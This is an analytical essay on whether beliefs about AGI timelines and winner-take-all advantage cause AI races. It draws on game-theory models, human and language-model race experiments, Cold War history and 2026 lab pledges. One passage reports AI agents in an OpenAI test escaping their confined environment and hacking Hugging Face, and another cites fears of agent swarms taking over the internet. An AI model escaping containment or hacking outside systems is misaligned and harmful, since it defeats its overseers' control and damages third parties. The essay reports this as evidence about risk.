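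More trust can make up for slow detection. If each firm thought the other had a 50% chance of being rational, two rational firms with a one-year detection delay would race forever less than 2% of the time. If each were certain the other was rational, they would always stop eventually as long as the delay was shorter than 15 years.

A rational rival could behave like the "crazy" type and never stop if it sincerely believed its AI was harmless. A lab that distrusts its rival may therefore doubt that the rival sees the danger, in which case trust depends partly on beliefs about the technology. Evidence of danger that convinced both labs could make each more willing to stop, partly because each would know the other had seen it.

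More danger doesn't always lead to restraint, though. Fudenberg and Koh also discuss a case in which the systems firms have already built remain dangerous after everyone stops, so stopping prevents only the danger that further progress would add. If the danger is higher by the same amount at every level of technology, firms race for longer, because they expect to survive for less time and so have less future profit to protect. People who think existing AI has already put everyone in serious danger, and that nothing can reduce it, might therefore see less reason to stop than people who think the danger lies ahead.

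### What a weaker belief in winning changes

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Their model can be used to test the effect of weakening one of the beliefs behind the race. In it, two states each choose to pause or race. The winner's AI is safe if the winner paused, but if it raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control, which harms both states equally. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers.

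A safe win is worth 1. The winner's advantage, W, is how much less the loser gets, so the loser gets 0.3 if W is 0.7 and nothing if W is 1. The harm from losing control, C, is measured on the same scale, so a C of 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good.

Suppose the two states are equally strong, so each has a 50% chance of winning if both make the same choice. With the technological uncertainty set to 0.1, which makes speed matter a lot, a state that races alone has an 82% chance of winning. The table gives each state's expected payoff when C is 1.2.

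| | Winner takes everything (W = 1) | Loser keeps 30% (W = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| **Race while the rival pauses** | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| **Pause while the rival races** | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| **Both race** | 0.25 | 0.37 |

When the winner takes everything, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does. When the loser keeps 30%, it becomes a trust dilemma, in which the best reply is to pause if the rival pauses and race if it races.

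If the winner takes everything, only racing is stable when C is below 1.59, both racing and pausing are stable when C is between 1.59 and 8.86, and only pausing is stable when C is above 8.86. If W is 0.7, these thresholds fall to 0.81 and 5.91.

At a C of 1.2, the weaker belief in winning makes restraint possible but is not enough to cause it. If two states were already racing, each would see the other racing and continue. A state should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 73% chance that its rival will pause too, and a government that has just watched its rival race would find it hard to be that confident.

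Beliefs about winning or danger affect both whether pausing can be worthwhile for a state and how much it must trust its rival before it pauses. The next table shows how likely the rival must be to pause for a state to do better by pausing too.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Winner takes everything | Loser keeps 30% |
|---|---|---|
| **1.2** | Always races | 73% |
| **3** | 48% | 23% |
| **6** | 13% | Always pauses |

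At a C of 3, a state that thinks its rival is 30% likely to pause will race if it believes the winner takes everything, but pause if it believes the loser keeps 30%. So even where racing and pausing are both stable outcomes, an argument about decisive advantage could change which one states choose. This would be easier if something else, such as inspections, had already made each side more confident that the other would pause.

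Uncertainty about the technology has a similar effect. If Roussel and colleagues' measure of it doubles, racing adds less to a state's chance of winning. If the winner takes everything, the limits fall to 0.76 and 2.16, so the range in which the choice between racing and restraint depends on trust becomes much narrower.

States with the same beliefs can also behave differently because one of them is ahead. Suppose the winner takes everything, C is 2, and one state would win 88% of the time if both went at the same pace. The leader does best to pause even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway and prefers to win safely. The laggard does best to race, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Neither choice depends on trust, and the leader's restraint does not slow its rival. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion".

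They argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and that a moratorium may therefore be closer to states' interests than people assume. As evidence, they cite open letters by researchers, polls, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI. But C measures this cost relative to the value of winning, so C might not rise if Aschenbrenner is right that governments that come to fear AI will also see more value in winning. In the model, both states also agree on C, whereas a state that took the danger seriously could face a rival that did not.

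### A race with real people

The same beliefs can lead to either racing or restraint if people reason as these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited participants online, paired them at random and told them they represented competing companies. In each round, both participants chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

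Whoever went further won 100 units, worth £2, and the two split the prize if they tied. A winner who had made unsafe choices might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race was otherwise the same in all three groups.

The table shows what players could expect to earn, in units, if each had to stick to one kind of development for the whole race.

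| | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both always safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Always unsafe against a safe rival** | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| **Always safe against an unsafe rival** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Both always unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |

With a cap of 10%, unsafe development earns more whatever the rival does. With a cap of 60% or 90%, it is best to do what the rival does, as in a trust dilemma. But participants chose again in each round, so they could also switch between safe and unsafe development. Under the 90% cap, someone facing a rival who was always unsafe could play safe once and unsafe afterwards, finish just behind and keep about 17 units. This was possible because only winners could suffer a setback, whereas a real AI catastrophe would also harm the company that came second.

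Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected fewer unsafe choices under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and they expected participants' general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how often they chose unsafe development. The data supported neither prediction. Participants made unsafe choices 56% of the time under both caps. The researchers then added the group with a 10% cap, which made unsafe choices 64% of the time. That difference was significant in a simple comparison of the groups, but not in regressions that controlled for what had happened earlier in the race.

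Those regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Their clearest result is that people tended to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. Depending on the regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafely in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis in advance, and they caution that it doesn't establish cause and effect. They had planned a different type of regression, which allows each pair its own general tendency toward unsafe choices. In that regression the figure was only 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, so some of the apparent imitation may reflect differences between pairs.

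The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the two most detailed regressions, people who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development if both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. The effect was barely significant in one regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). In the simpler regressions, people who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. Falling behind may well make people take risks, but this experiment provides only weak evidence that it does.

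Participants in the same group had the same rules, prize and information about the danger, yet their choices seem to have varied with what their rivals did. That is roughly what we would expect if the same beliefs about the prize and the danger could lead to either racing or restraint. The difference between the 60% and 90% caps also had no visible effect on how often people chose unsafely, which suggests that telling people about a greater danger may not be enough to slow them down.

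But the experiment did not hold beliefs about rivals fixed or measure what participants expected their rivals to do. Someone who copied a rival's unsafe choice may have expected more unsafe choices, or may have wanted to get even. The experiment also didn't vary the size of the prize or the expected length of the race, so it can't show how strongly beliefs about advantage or timelines would have affected the same people. Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn at most £5 more, while the head of an AI lab has far more to lose. A setback also hurt only the person who had taken the risk, so the experiment left out the hazard externality.

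### The same race played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the models' share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The share was 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 56% for people. People differed from one another much more than repeated runs of the same model did.

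The language models also seemed to respond to different things. The rival's last choice best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. The best predictor for GPT-5-nano was the distance between the two players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the cap on the risk. If companies used such systems to advise on or make competitive decisions, the outcome could depend partly on which system they chose, even if the companies' own beliefs were the same.

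None of this shows that the systems weighed the prize against the danger. Pham and colleagues tested how well a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models whose play they compared with people's. In the models where they tried it, a single sentence describing the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of as cautious raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, however, attitudes to risk measured before the race barely predicted how they played.

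## What happened to races when the beliefs behind them changed

If beliefs produce a race, learning that a rival has hardly been racing should slow it down. Nobody in these experiments learned this halfway through, but the US government has learned it twice, about the German atomic bomb program in 1944 and the Soviet missile program in 1961.

### What a fair test needs

We can count such a case for or against the belief-first view only if we know which belief changed. In both American cases, the news undermined only one assumption in the argument for racing, that somebody else was racing. Nobody in Washington had concluded that the weapon was far off or would make little difference. So the two cases are weaker evidence of what would happen if people stopped expecting AGI soon.

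The effect also depends on whose belief changed. Scientists who lose their reason for building a weapon can resign, but the work will continue unless the people paying for it change their minds too. Something else that changed at the same time, such as the course of a war, may have affected the work even if no belief had changed.

Money already spent is the hardest thing to allow for. Suppose a weapon costs 20 to develop and is worth 30 to a government with a rival but only 10 to one without. Only a government that believed it had a rival would start. If it learned after spending 5 that it had no rival, it should stop, because it would have to spend another 15 to get something worth 10. If it learned this after spending 15, it should carry on, because finishing would cost only another 5. The false belief caused the project in both cases. A project that continues after the belief behind it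 has changed is therefore weak evidence against the view that beliefs cause races. Decisions about new orders are better evidence, because the government has not yet paid for those orders.

### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible. The physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build one first, and Makhijani (1995) writes in *“Always” the target?* that they all joined the American project because of this fear.

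But fear of Germany did not produce a crash programme on its own. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes the American effort of the next two years as small, slow and disorganised (*Alex Wellerstein's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2013). As late as 1941 James Conant, the president of Harvard, thought physicists would be more useful working on radar. Late that year a British study, the MAUD Report, argued that a bomb would be fairly easy to make. Wellerstein thinks the Americans would probably have kept exploring the idea without building anything if the British had not intervened. The British were too optimistic. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, expected the bomb to cost $400 million, and it cost $2 billion. So the race began in earnest only when people who already feared Germany also came to believe, wrongly, that the bomb would be easy, as we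 would expect if the beliefs multiply.

Germany had much the same physics, but according to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on races that began by mistake, the Nazis decided against an atomic programme in June 1942. Their physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. This also fits the belief-first view, since only the country that expected a bomb in time raced to build one. But Germany was also short of raw materials and workers, which might have been enough to prevent a programme, and it didn't know how much the Americans were investing.

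The Americans learned that Germany had no bomb from the Alsos Mission, a unit of scientists and soldiers that followed the Allied armies through Europe. By November 1944 its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany was also unlikely to get one in a reasonable time, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. His evidence included documents from Strasbourg, which he later said were found eight months before the first American test, as quoted by Quinn (2014) in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Watson (2018) claims in *The Bomb That Wasn’t Needed* that Churchill's government knew for well over a year that there would be no German bomb and did not tell the Americans. If he is right, the Americans could have learned this when much more of the money was still unspent.

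One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, did leave. He writes in *Rotblat Account* that his whole purpose at Los Alamos had disappeared, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He says others stayed most often because they wanted to know whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought the majority were content to let others decide how to use their work. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos insisted that Rotblat not tell anyone why he was leaving, so his example could not influence his colleagues.

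Officials were considering other uses for the bomb long before the news about Germany. In May 1943 the Military Policy Committee, a small group of senior officials and officers, discussed where to use the first bomb and favoured a Japanese fleet in the Pacific, because they thought the Germans would be more likely than the Japanese to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. Makhijani considers this discussion speculative, since the project was still at an early stage. But Rotblat recalls General Leslie Groves, the project's director, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By 1945 officials were also worried about having nothing to show for the money. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, warned Roosevelt that a failed project would face "relentless investigation and criticism".

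Makhijani concludes that the discovery about Germany "made no difference". This counts against the strong belief-first view that the Americans were hurrying only because of Germany. But the case is a poor test, because the United States was still at war with Japan and had already built much of what it needed. Fear of a German bomb could have been necessary to start the project even if it was no longer needed by the end.

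American behavior after the war is more informative. Wellerstein told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that output fell at Hanford, which made the plutonium, and that by 1947 the country had almost no bombs ready to use. Production did not recover until about 1948 or 1949. American leaders still believed in the bomb and expected the Soviet Union to get one. Most scientists thought that would take three to five years, and Groves thought it would take ten to twenty. So a country with a monopoly and no rival close behind stopped hurrying, as the argument for racing implies it should. Production also slowed because the carbon in the reactors was expanding under radiation and because the transfer of the work from the army to a civilian commission took until 1947.

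Meanwhile the Soviet Union, which had been working on nuclear weapons since about 1943, began a serious attempt to build one in 1945. It had at least three spies at Los Alamos. Wellerstein isn't sure that they saved the Soviets much time, because the head of the programme distrusted them and had his scientists repeat the American experiments. But the American project at least showed that a bomb was possible. The United States probably hastened the start of a race with the Soviet Union by trying to beat Germany, which wasn't racing. This fits the feedback view.

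### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That same year an official American study, the Gaither Report, warned of a "missile gap". American agencies never agreed on how large the gap would be. This table shows how many Soviet missiles the agencies expected to be on launchers, according to a CIA paper, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

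| Forecast made in 1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| **Army and Navy** | 50 | 200 |
| **CIA** | 150 | 400 |
| **Air Force** | 200 | 700 |

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, later wrote that the 1961 intelligence estimate showed four Soviet missiles, while the United States had about forty. The essay on mistaken races dates this estimate to June, but Gresham's article on the missile gap gives a figure of 50 to 100 for the June estimate, so the count of four probably came later that year. By September, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* described the Soviet force as small and likely to stay small for some months.

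The Kennedy administration had reason to doubt the gap even earlier. In *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, Reeves recalls a newspaper headline announcing that Kennedy's own defence study had found no evidence of the gap, an awkward finding because Kennedy had campaigned on it.

Correcting the mistake did not stop the build-up. At about the time of the September estimate, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended that the 1963 budget fund 150 Minuteman missiles, 50 of them mobile, and 96 Polaris missiles for submarines. By the end of 1963 the government had approved 950 Minuteman missiles. The plan for 1967 to 1971, *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, kept the force at 1,000, about 25 times as many intercontinental missiles as the country had when it learned it was ahead. Many of these were new orders, so money already spent cannot explain them all.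 Of the historical cases, this is the strongest evidence that a race can continue after people learn they were wrong about their rival.

The Americans had learned that they were ahead, but they still had reason to expect the Soviet missile force to grow. The September estimate attributed the small Soviet force mainly to a decision to develop a smaller missile instead of building many of the cumbersome early ones. It projected 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. The forecast was good, since a later State Department *National Intelligence Estimate* put the number at 105 to 120 in October of that year.

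The Air Force had asked for 600 Minuteman missiles in fixed silos in the 1963 budget, while McNamara recommended 100. Gresham reports that the general in charge of the American bombers pressed for 10,000 in total. McNamara planned to cut annual spending on the forces covered by his memorandum from $9.3 billion in 1962 to $4.1 billion in 1967, and he rejected service proposals that would have added $9.7 billion over the last five of those years. The corrected estimate may have made it easier for him to refuse. But defence secretaries often turn down such requests, and nobody knows how many missiles he would have bought if the gap had been real.

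The Army and Navy, which had expected fewer Soviet missiles, also recommended only 100 of these Minutemen. The Air Force may have had better reasons for its higher forecast, but it would also operate the American missiles. Its interest in the race may have influenced its beliefs about the Soviet Union, as the feedback view suggests.

Planners also had a reason to buy missiles that did not depend on how many the Soviets had. A government comment on the missile programme, published by the State Department, compared forces of 950 and 1,200 Minutemen. The smaller force could cover every Soviet missile launcher, bomber base and submarine base, but not fighter bases or targets in Eastern Europe. A planner who counts targets this way will want hundreds of missiles even if the other side has only four. In the 1963 *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, Johnson's budget director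 suggested postponing the last 50 missiles. He expected two objections, neither of which required believing that the Soviets were ahead: estimates of the Soviet force were uncertain, and McNamara had already cut the Air Force's request and won the agreement of the other chiefs.

By then the race was becoming real. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that American estimates in the 1960s tended to be too low for later years, because analysts had not recognised how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. Having overestimated the Soviet Union while it was holding back, the Americans underestimated it once it was trying to catch up. This is close to what the feedback view predicts, although the Soviet Union might have built a large force anyway.

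The way the Americans announced the correction may have made things worse. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, gave a speech that showed the Soviets that the United States had discovered the truth, and Kennedy then promised to do whatever was needed "to protect our lead". *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the speech humiliated the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and led to the largest nuclear test in history nine days later. A test of that size must have taken longer than nine days to prepare, so the speech can hardly have been its main cause. But Khrushchev had been exaggerating his missile production, and he learned from the public correction that his bluff had failed and that he was behind. The correction therefore gave the Soviets a new reason to race, even though it removed an American one.

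Correcting one mistaken belief also did not prevent the next one. Earlier in the 1950s, American intelligence had predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built its own fleet to more than 2,500. The Soviets made only 93 of the bomber in question. Belief in the missile gap took hold soon afterwards.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union made a similar mistake about the United States. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and his administration destroyed the country's stocks. In 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning them. According to *Are you really in a race?*, Soviet leaders thought the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed they would cheat. At least partly for this reason, the Soviets secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme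 in history.

The truth had been public from the beginning, but the Soviets did not believe it. The treaty provided for no inspections that could have convinced them, and a government that was cheating could easily suppose that its rival was cheating too. The case supports the belief-first view if the suspicion was sincere, and the competition-first view if mistrust between the two countries would have produced the programme whatever the evidence. The evidence here is a single paragraph in an essay about mistaken races, which is not enough to tell which view is right.

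It is also unclear whether better evidence would have ended the programme. Ken Alibek, one of its senior officials, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he visited former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found no sign of a programme. Like Rotblat, he quit soon after losing his reason to continue. But the Soviet Union broke up that month, so nobody can say what its leaders would have done if they had accepted his conclusion.

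### Longer forecasts in 2025

AI forecasts have also changed, though less suddenly. In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the main author of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030, a couple of years later than he had forecast that spring.

Spending kept rising in 2026, as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta raised their combined plans for the year by more than a tenth between January and October. Google also released Flash models in quick succession that year, with no obvious pause.

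This is at most weak evidence for the competition-first view, because it meets almost none of the conditions for a fair test. The forecast that changed came from someone outside the companies, and in January 2026 Hassabis and Amodei still expected very powerful AI within a few years. The change was also small. A company that expects AGI in 2030 instead of 2028 has almost as much reason to build data centres, which take years to plan and finish. Demand for AI was also growing, which would have justified some of the spending by itself.

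The Trump administration is a slightly better case, because the people who shaped its policy did reject the idea that AGI was near. They loosened chip controls while still talking about a race, but Nvidia's lobbying may explain the change equally well as their doubts about AGI.

### Shorter timelines and calls for restraint in 2026

In 2026 the people running the labs were worried that progress was becoming too fast, and several of them called for pacing it so that safety work could keep up. Those calls don't fit the simplest version of the view that beliefs drive the race, in which a lab should hurry more when it comes to think AGI is closer.

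Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* traces calls for a slowdown back to June, when Anthropic spoke of slowing or suspending development. In late July Altman said developers might need to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up. The same month, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually gathered 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

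The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They explained that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

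John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. Such knowledge could be valuable in a trust dilemma but would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a lab is more likely to hold back if it knows that its rivals see the danger and know that it does too. Signers gave up very little in either case, so we can't tell from the signatures which game the labs thought they were playing.

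On 12 September Amodei went further and wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Altman and Musk agreed, and Martin adds that Google's leadership did too within a day. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists three steps that Amodei proposed: companies would bring in outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democracies would try to bring authoritarian governments into a global effort.

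The evidence of danger had changed as well as the timeline. During an OpenAI test that summer, AI agents had broken out of their confined environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. This fits the prediction that pacing becomes stable when the danger is high enough. But because both had changed, the episode can't show what shorter timelines do on their own. If Amodei had expected the same rapid progress from systems that had never misbehaved, he might have seen it only as a reason to get there first.

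Some people in the labs had believed in the danger for longer, but the labs had still raced. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit a few days before Amodei's essay and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. If he was right, fear of disaster was not enough to make a lab slow down while it expected the others to continue.

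### An agreement without a speed limit

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the first joint agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor check it again, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

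The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, and sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

Gan estimates how much such controls could achieve if they changed only the labs' safety work. If they led each of the three racing labs in his model to put 25% of its compute into safety research instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would put all their other compute into capability research, leaving none for customers. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. If the audits instead made safety research more productive,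 the labs would respond to the lower danger by going faster, which would cancel 26% to 34% of the benefit. His estimates leave out the direct effects of oversight, such as an auditor noticing that an AI model has escaped from its test environment, so they may understate what the accord could do.

An agreement on speed could break competition law, because rivals would be agreeing to hold back a product. The accord largely avoids this problem, though Gan notes that even its promise of regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. A lab could therefore sincerely want a common limit and still be wary of negotiating one without the government's permission.

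### What the labs did next

Events on the day of the signing show how hard it is to infer what companies will do from what they say. OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more capable and independent. The same day, Basu recounts, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models first broke into other organisations' computers. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its public share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu reports that the company was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay would not necessarily leave it with less money to spend. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned that its technology might pose existential risks.

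Spending plans barely changed between July and October. Microsoft made a small cut because suppliers were late, not because it was more cautious. Releases also continued, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

The calls may still have been sincere. Labs had probably finished much of the work on the autumn's models before September, and the companies had ordered many of their chips and buildings even earlier. The most relevant figure would be the share of compute each lab uses to make its next models more capable, but labs do not publish it. A lab could have cut that share in October without affecting its releases by December.

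Keeping some of the promises would have drawbacks for the labs. Amodei said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman committed OpenAI to similar oversight. Evaluators inside a lab might embarrass it or delay a release. They could also detect a lab secretly speeding up, which matters in the models where each lab holds back only while it can see its rival doing the same. The access would make it easier to verify that a lab is holding back, but it would not require any lab to do so.

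The November proposals did address speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined laws that would let the government block risky training and make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to The Next Web, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed on 30 November that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

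A 90-day wait would be short compared with the gap of more than four years between racing and the common rule in Gan's model. If one such wait delayed all three of his labs by three months, and each month removed as much danger as the first, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 68%. Repeated waits would lower it further. The larger change would be that the rule applied to every lab, so none would lose its position by obeying it.

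What happened that autumn is consistent with the competition-first view. The leaders changed what they said about the danger, but each still had customers, investors and rivals to think about, and no company announced that it would slow down alone. It is also consistent with the belief-first view, on which there was no reason to expect the race to end, because the labs had come to fear disaster more but still believed that AGI was near and that being first would matter. Amodei warned that not building AI might leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

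On the feedback view, the calls' effect on other people's expectations matters. When every major American lab endorsed pacing, each could become more confident that the others would join in. But hearing that AI might soon automate its own research could also persuade investors and governments that the prize was closer than they had thought. AI stocks fell in the week of Amodei's essay, which suggests that investors at first paid more attention to the prospect of a slowdown, but at the end of the month they were still willing to discuss trillion-dollar valuations.

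As in 1944, the people who had changed their minds were not always the ones paying. Amazon finances and supplies much of the computing power behind Anthropic, and its executives had not joined the September calls. Their plan to spend even more in 2027 was a new decision, not an earlier commitment, and they announced it a month after Amodei asked the industry to slow down.

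## Whether changing the beliefs would reduce every risky choice

On the belief-first view, AI developers and funders would race less if they all came to think that AGI was far off and that nobody would gain much by getting there first. But beliefs can also affect a lab's risky choices independently of the race.

### Two paths from beliefs to choices

In an example with invented numbers, strong beliefs about timelines and advantage give an 80% chance of an intense race, and weak beliefs give a 40% chance. Otherwise the race is mild. A lab must decide whether to shorten its tests and whether to hand research to AI systems that nobody can properly check. The table gives the chance that it takes either one of these risks.

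| | Strong beliefs | Weak beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Intense race** | 60% | 50% |
| **Mild race** | 30% | 20% |

The two choices are independent once we know the beliefs and the race. With strong beliefs, the chance that the lab takes a given risk is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%. With weak beliefs, it is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%. The chance that the lab takes both risks falls proportionally more, from 30.6% to 12.4%.

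Of the 22-percentage-point fall in the chance of each risky choice, 12 points come from weaker beliefs making an intense race less likely. If an intense race became only 40% likely but the lab's own beliefs stayed strong, the chance of each risky choice would be 42%. The other 10 points come from the direct effect of the beliefs on the lab. The split is the same whichever effect we calculate first, because the two effects add here, whereas the causes in Gan's model multiply.

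For an outsider who thinks strong and weak beliefs are equally likely, the average chance of each risky choice is 43%. Multiplying 43% by 43% gives an 18.5% chance of both, but the correct figure is 21.5%, the average of 30.6% and 12.4%. The error is larger with four such choices, where multiplication gives 3.4% instead of 6.6%. If the lab takes the first risk, the outsider should raise their estimate of the chance that it takes the second from 43% to 50%.

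A rule that slowed everyone down would change the race but not the beliefs.

| | Each risky choice | Both |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong beliefs, no rule** | 54% | 30.6% |
| **Weak beliefs, no rule** | 32% | 12.4% |
| **Strong beliefs, and a rule that halves the chance of an intense race** | 42% | 19.8% |
| **Strong beliefs, and a rule that guarantees a mild race** | 30% | 9% |

The perfect rule does slightly better than weakening the beliefs. But if a rule left more than about a 7% chance of an intense race, weakening the beliefs would reduce each risk by more.

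All of this assumes that strong beliefs make the lab more reckless however hard its rivals are racing. For some choices, they might make it more careful, so weakening them might help little or even increase the risk. Suppose that strong beliefs lower the chance of a certain risky choice to 40% in an intense race and 10% in a mild one, while the figures for weak beliefs stay at 50% and 20%. Weakening the beliefs now reduces the overall chance only from 34% to 32%, because it makes an intense race less likely but also removes a reason for caution. Guaranteeing a mild race while the beliefs stay strong would reduce it to 10%. If strong beliefs lowered the chance by 15 points instead of 10, weakening them would increase the risk.

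### Four choices in real labs

The evidence about real labs consists of arguments and a few cases, which can suggest the direction of each effect but not its size.

Short timelines seem to shorten tests mainly through competition with rivals, as the people who described OpenAI's tests to the Financial Times believed. Some officials openly accept more risk for the sake of speed. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Short timelines may also have a direct effect, which even a monopolist would notice. A three-month test takes up a quarter of the life of a model that its developer will replace after a year, but half the life of one it will replace after six months.

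But short timelines can also lead to more testing. In March 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested in *Import AI 405* that if powerful AI were to arrive by 2027, governments might want to make outside testing compulsory before release. He called this extremely costly and expected people to regret it if the forecast was wrong. The same belief could therefore lead a lab to cut its voluntary tests and a government to impose compulsory ones.

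A race can also make tests less useful even if it doesn't shorten them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a developer gains little from learning that a model is dangerous if it cannot then hold the model back. They draw on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who calls the ability to hold back "capability restraint". Much safety research consists of tests and audits that depend on this ability.

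Security is the clearest case in which short timelines can encourage caution. Strict security slows researchers down, so a lab in a hurry has reason to neglect it. Arbel and Tokson think this pressure contributes to the weak defences of American labs. But a lab that expects to build decisive AI also has more to lose from theft, especially if it has rivals. Clark thought short timelines might justify security that would make life "extremely unpleasant and annoying" for a lab's own staff. If AI took longer to arrive than expected, he thought labs would tire of such measures and drop them.

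Good security takes a long time to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale, the highest level of which can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state. They place AI companies at level two or three and think the companies could not reach level four or five within a few months. A lab that expects AGI in two years should therefore start at once, while a lab that expects it in twenty could reasonably wait.

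The decision to automate AI research probably depends most directly on beliefs about timelines. OpenAI's plan in 2023 was to build an AI researcher about as good as a human one and use it to work out how to make more powerful systems do what people intend. This plan would appeal to someone who thinks human researchers will run out of time, whether or not anyone else is racing. Rivals add pressure. Arbel and Tokson expect competitors to give AI systems too much authority because people are slow, and they point to drones in the war in Ukraine that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

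Yet people who expect an intelligence explosion also have the most reason to fear automated research. Amodei's proposal to wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one applies to this kind of research. A lab that thought its models were ordinary tools would see no need to wait. If it was wrong, its doubts about AGI would have led it to take a risk that a believer might have avoided.

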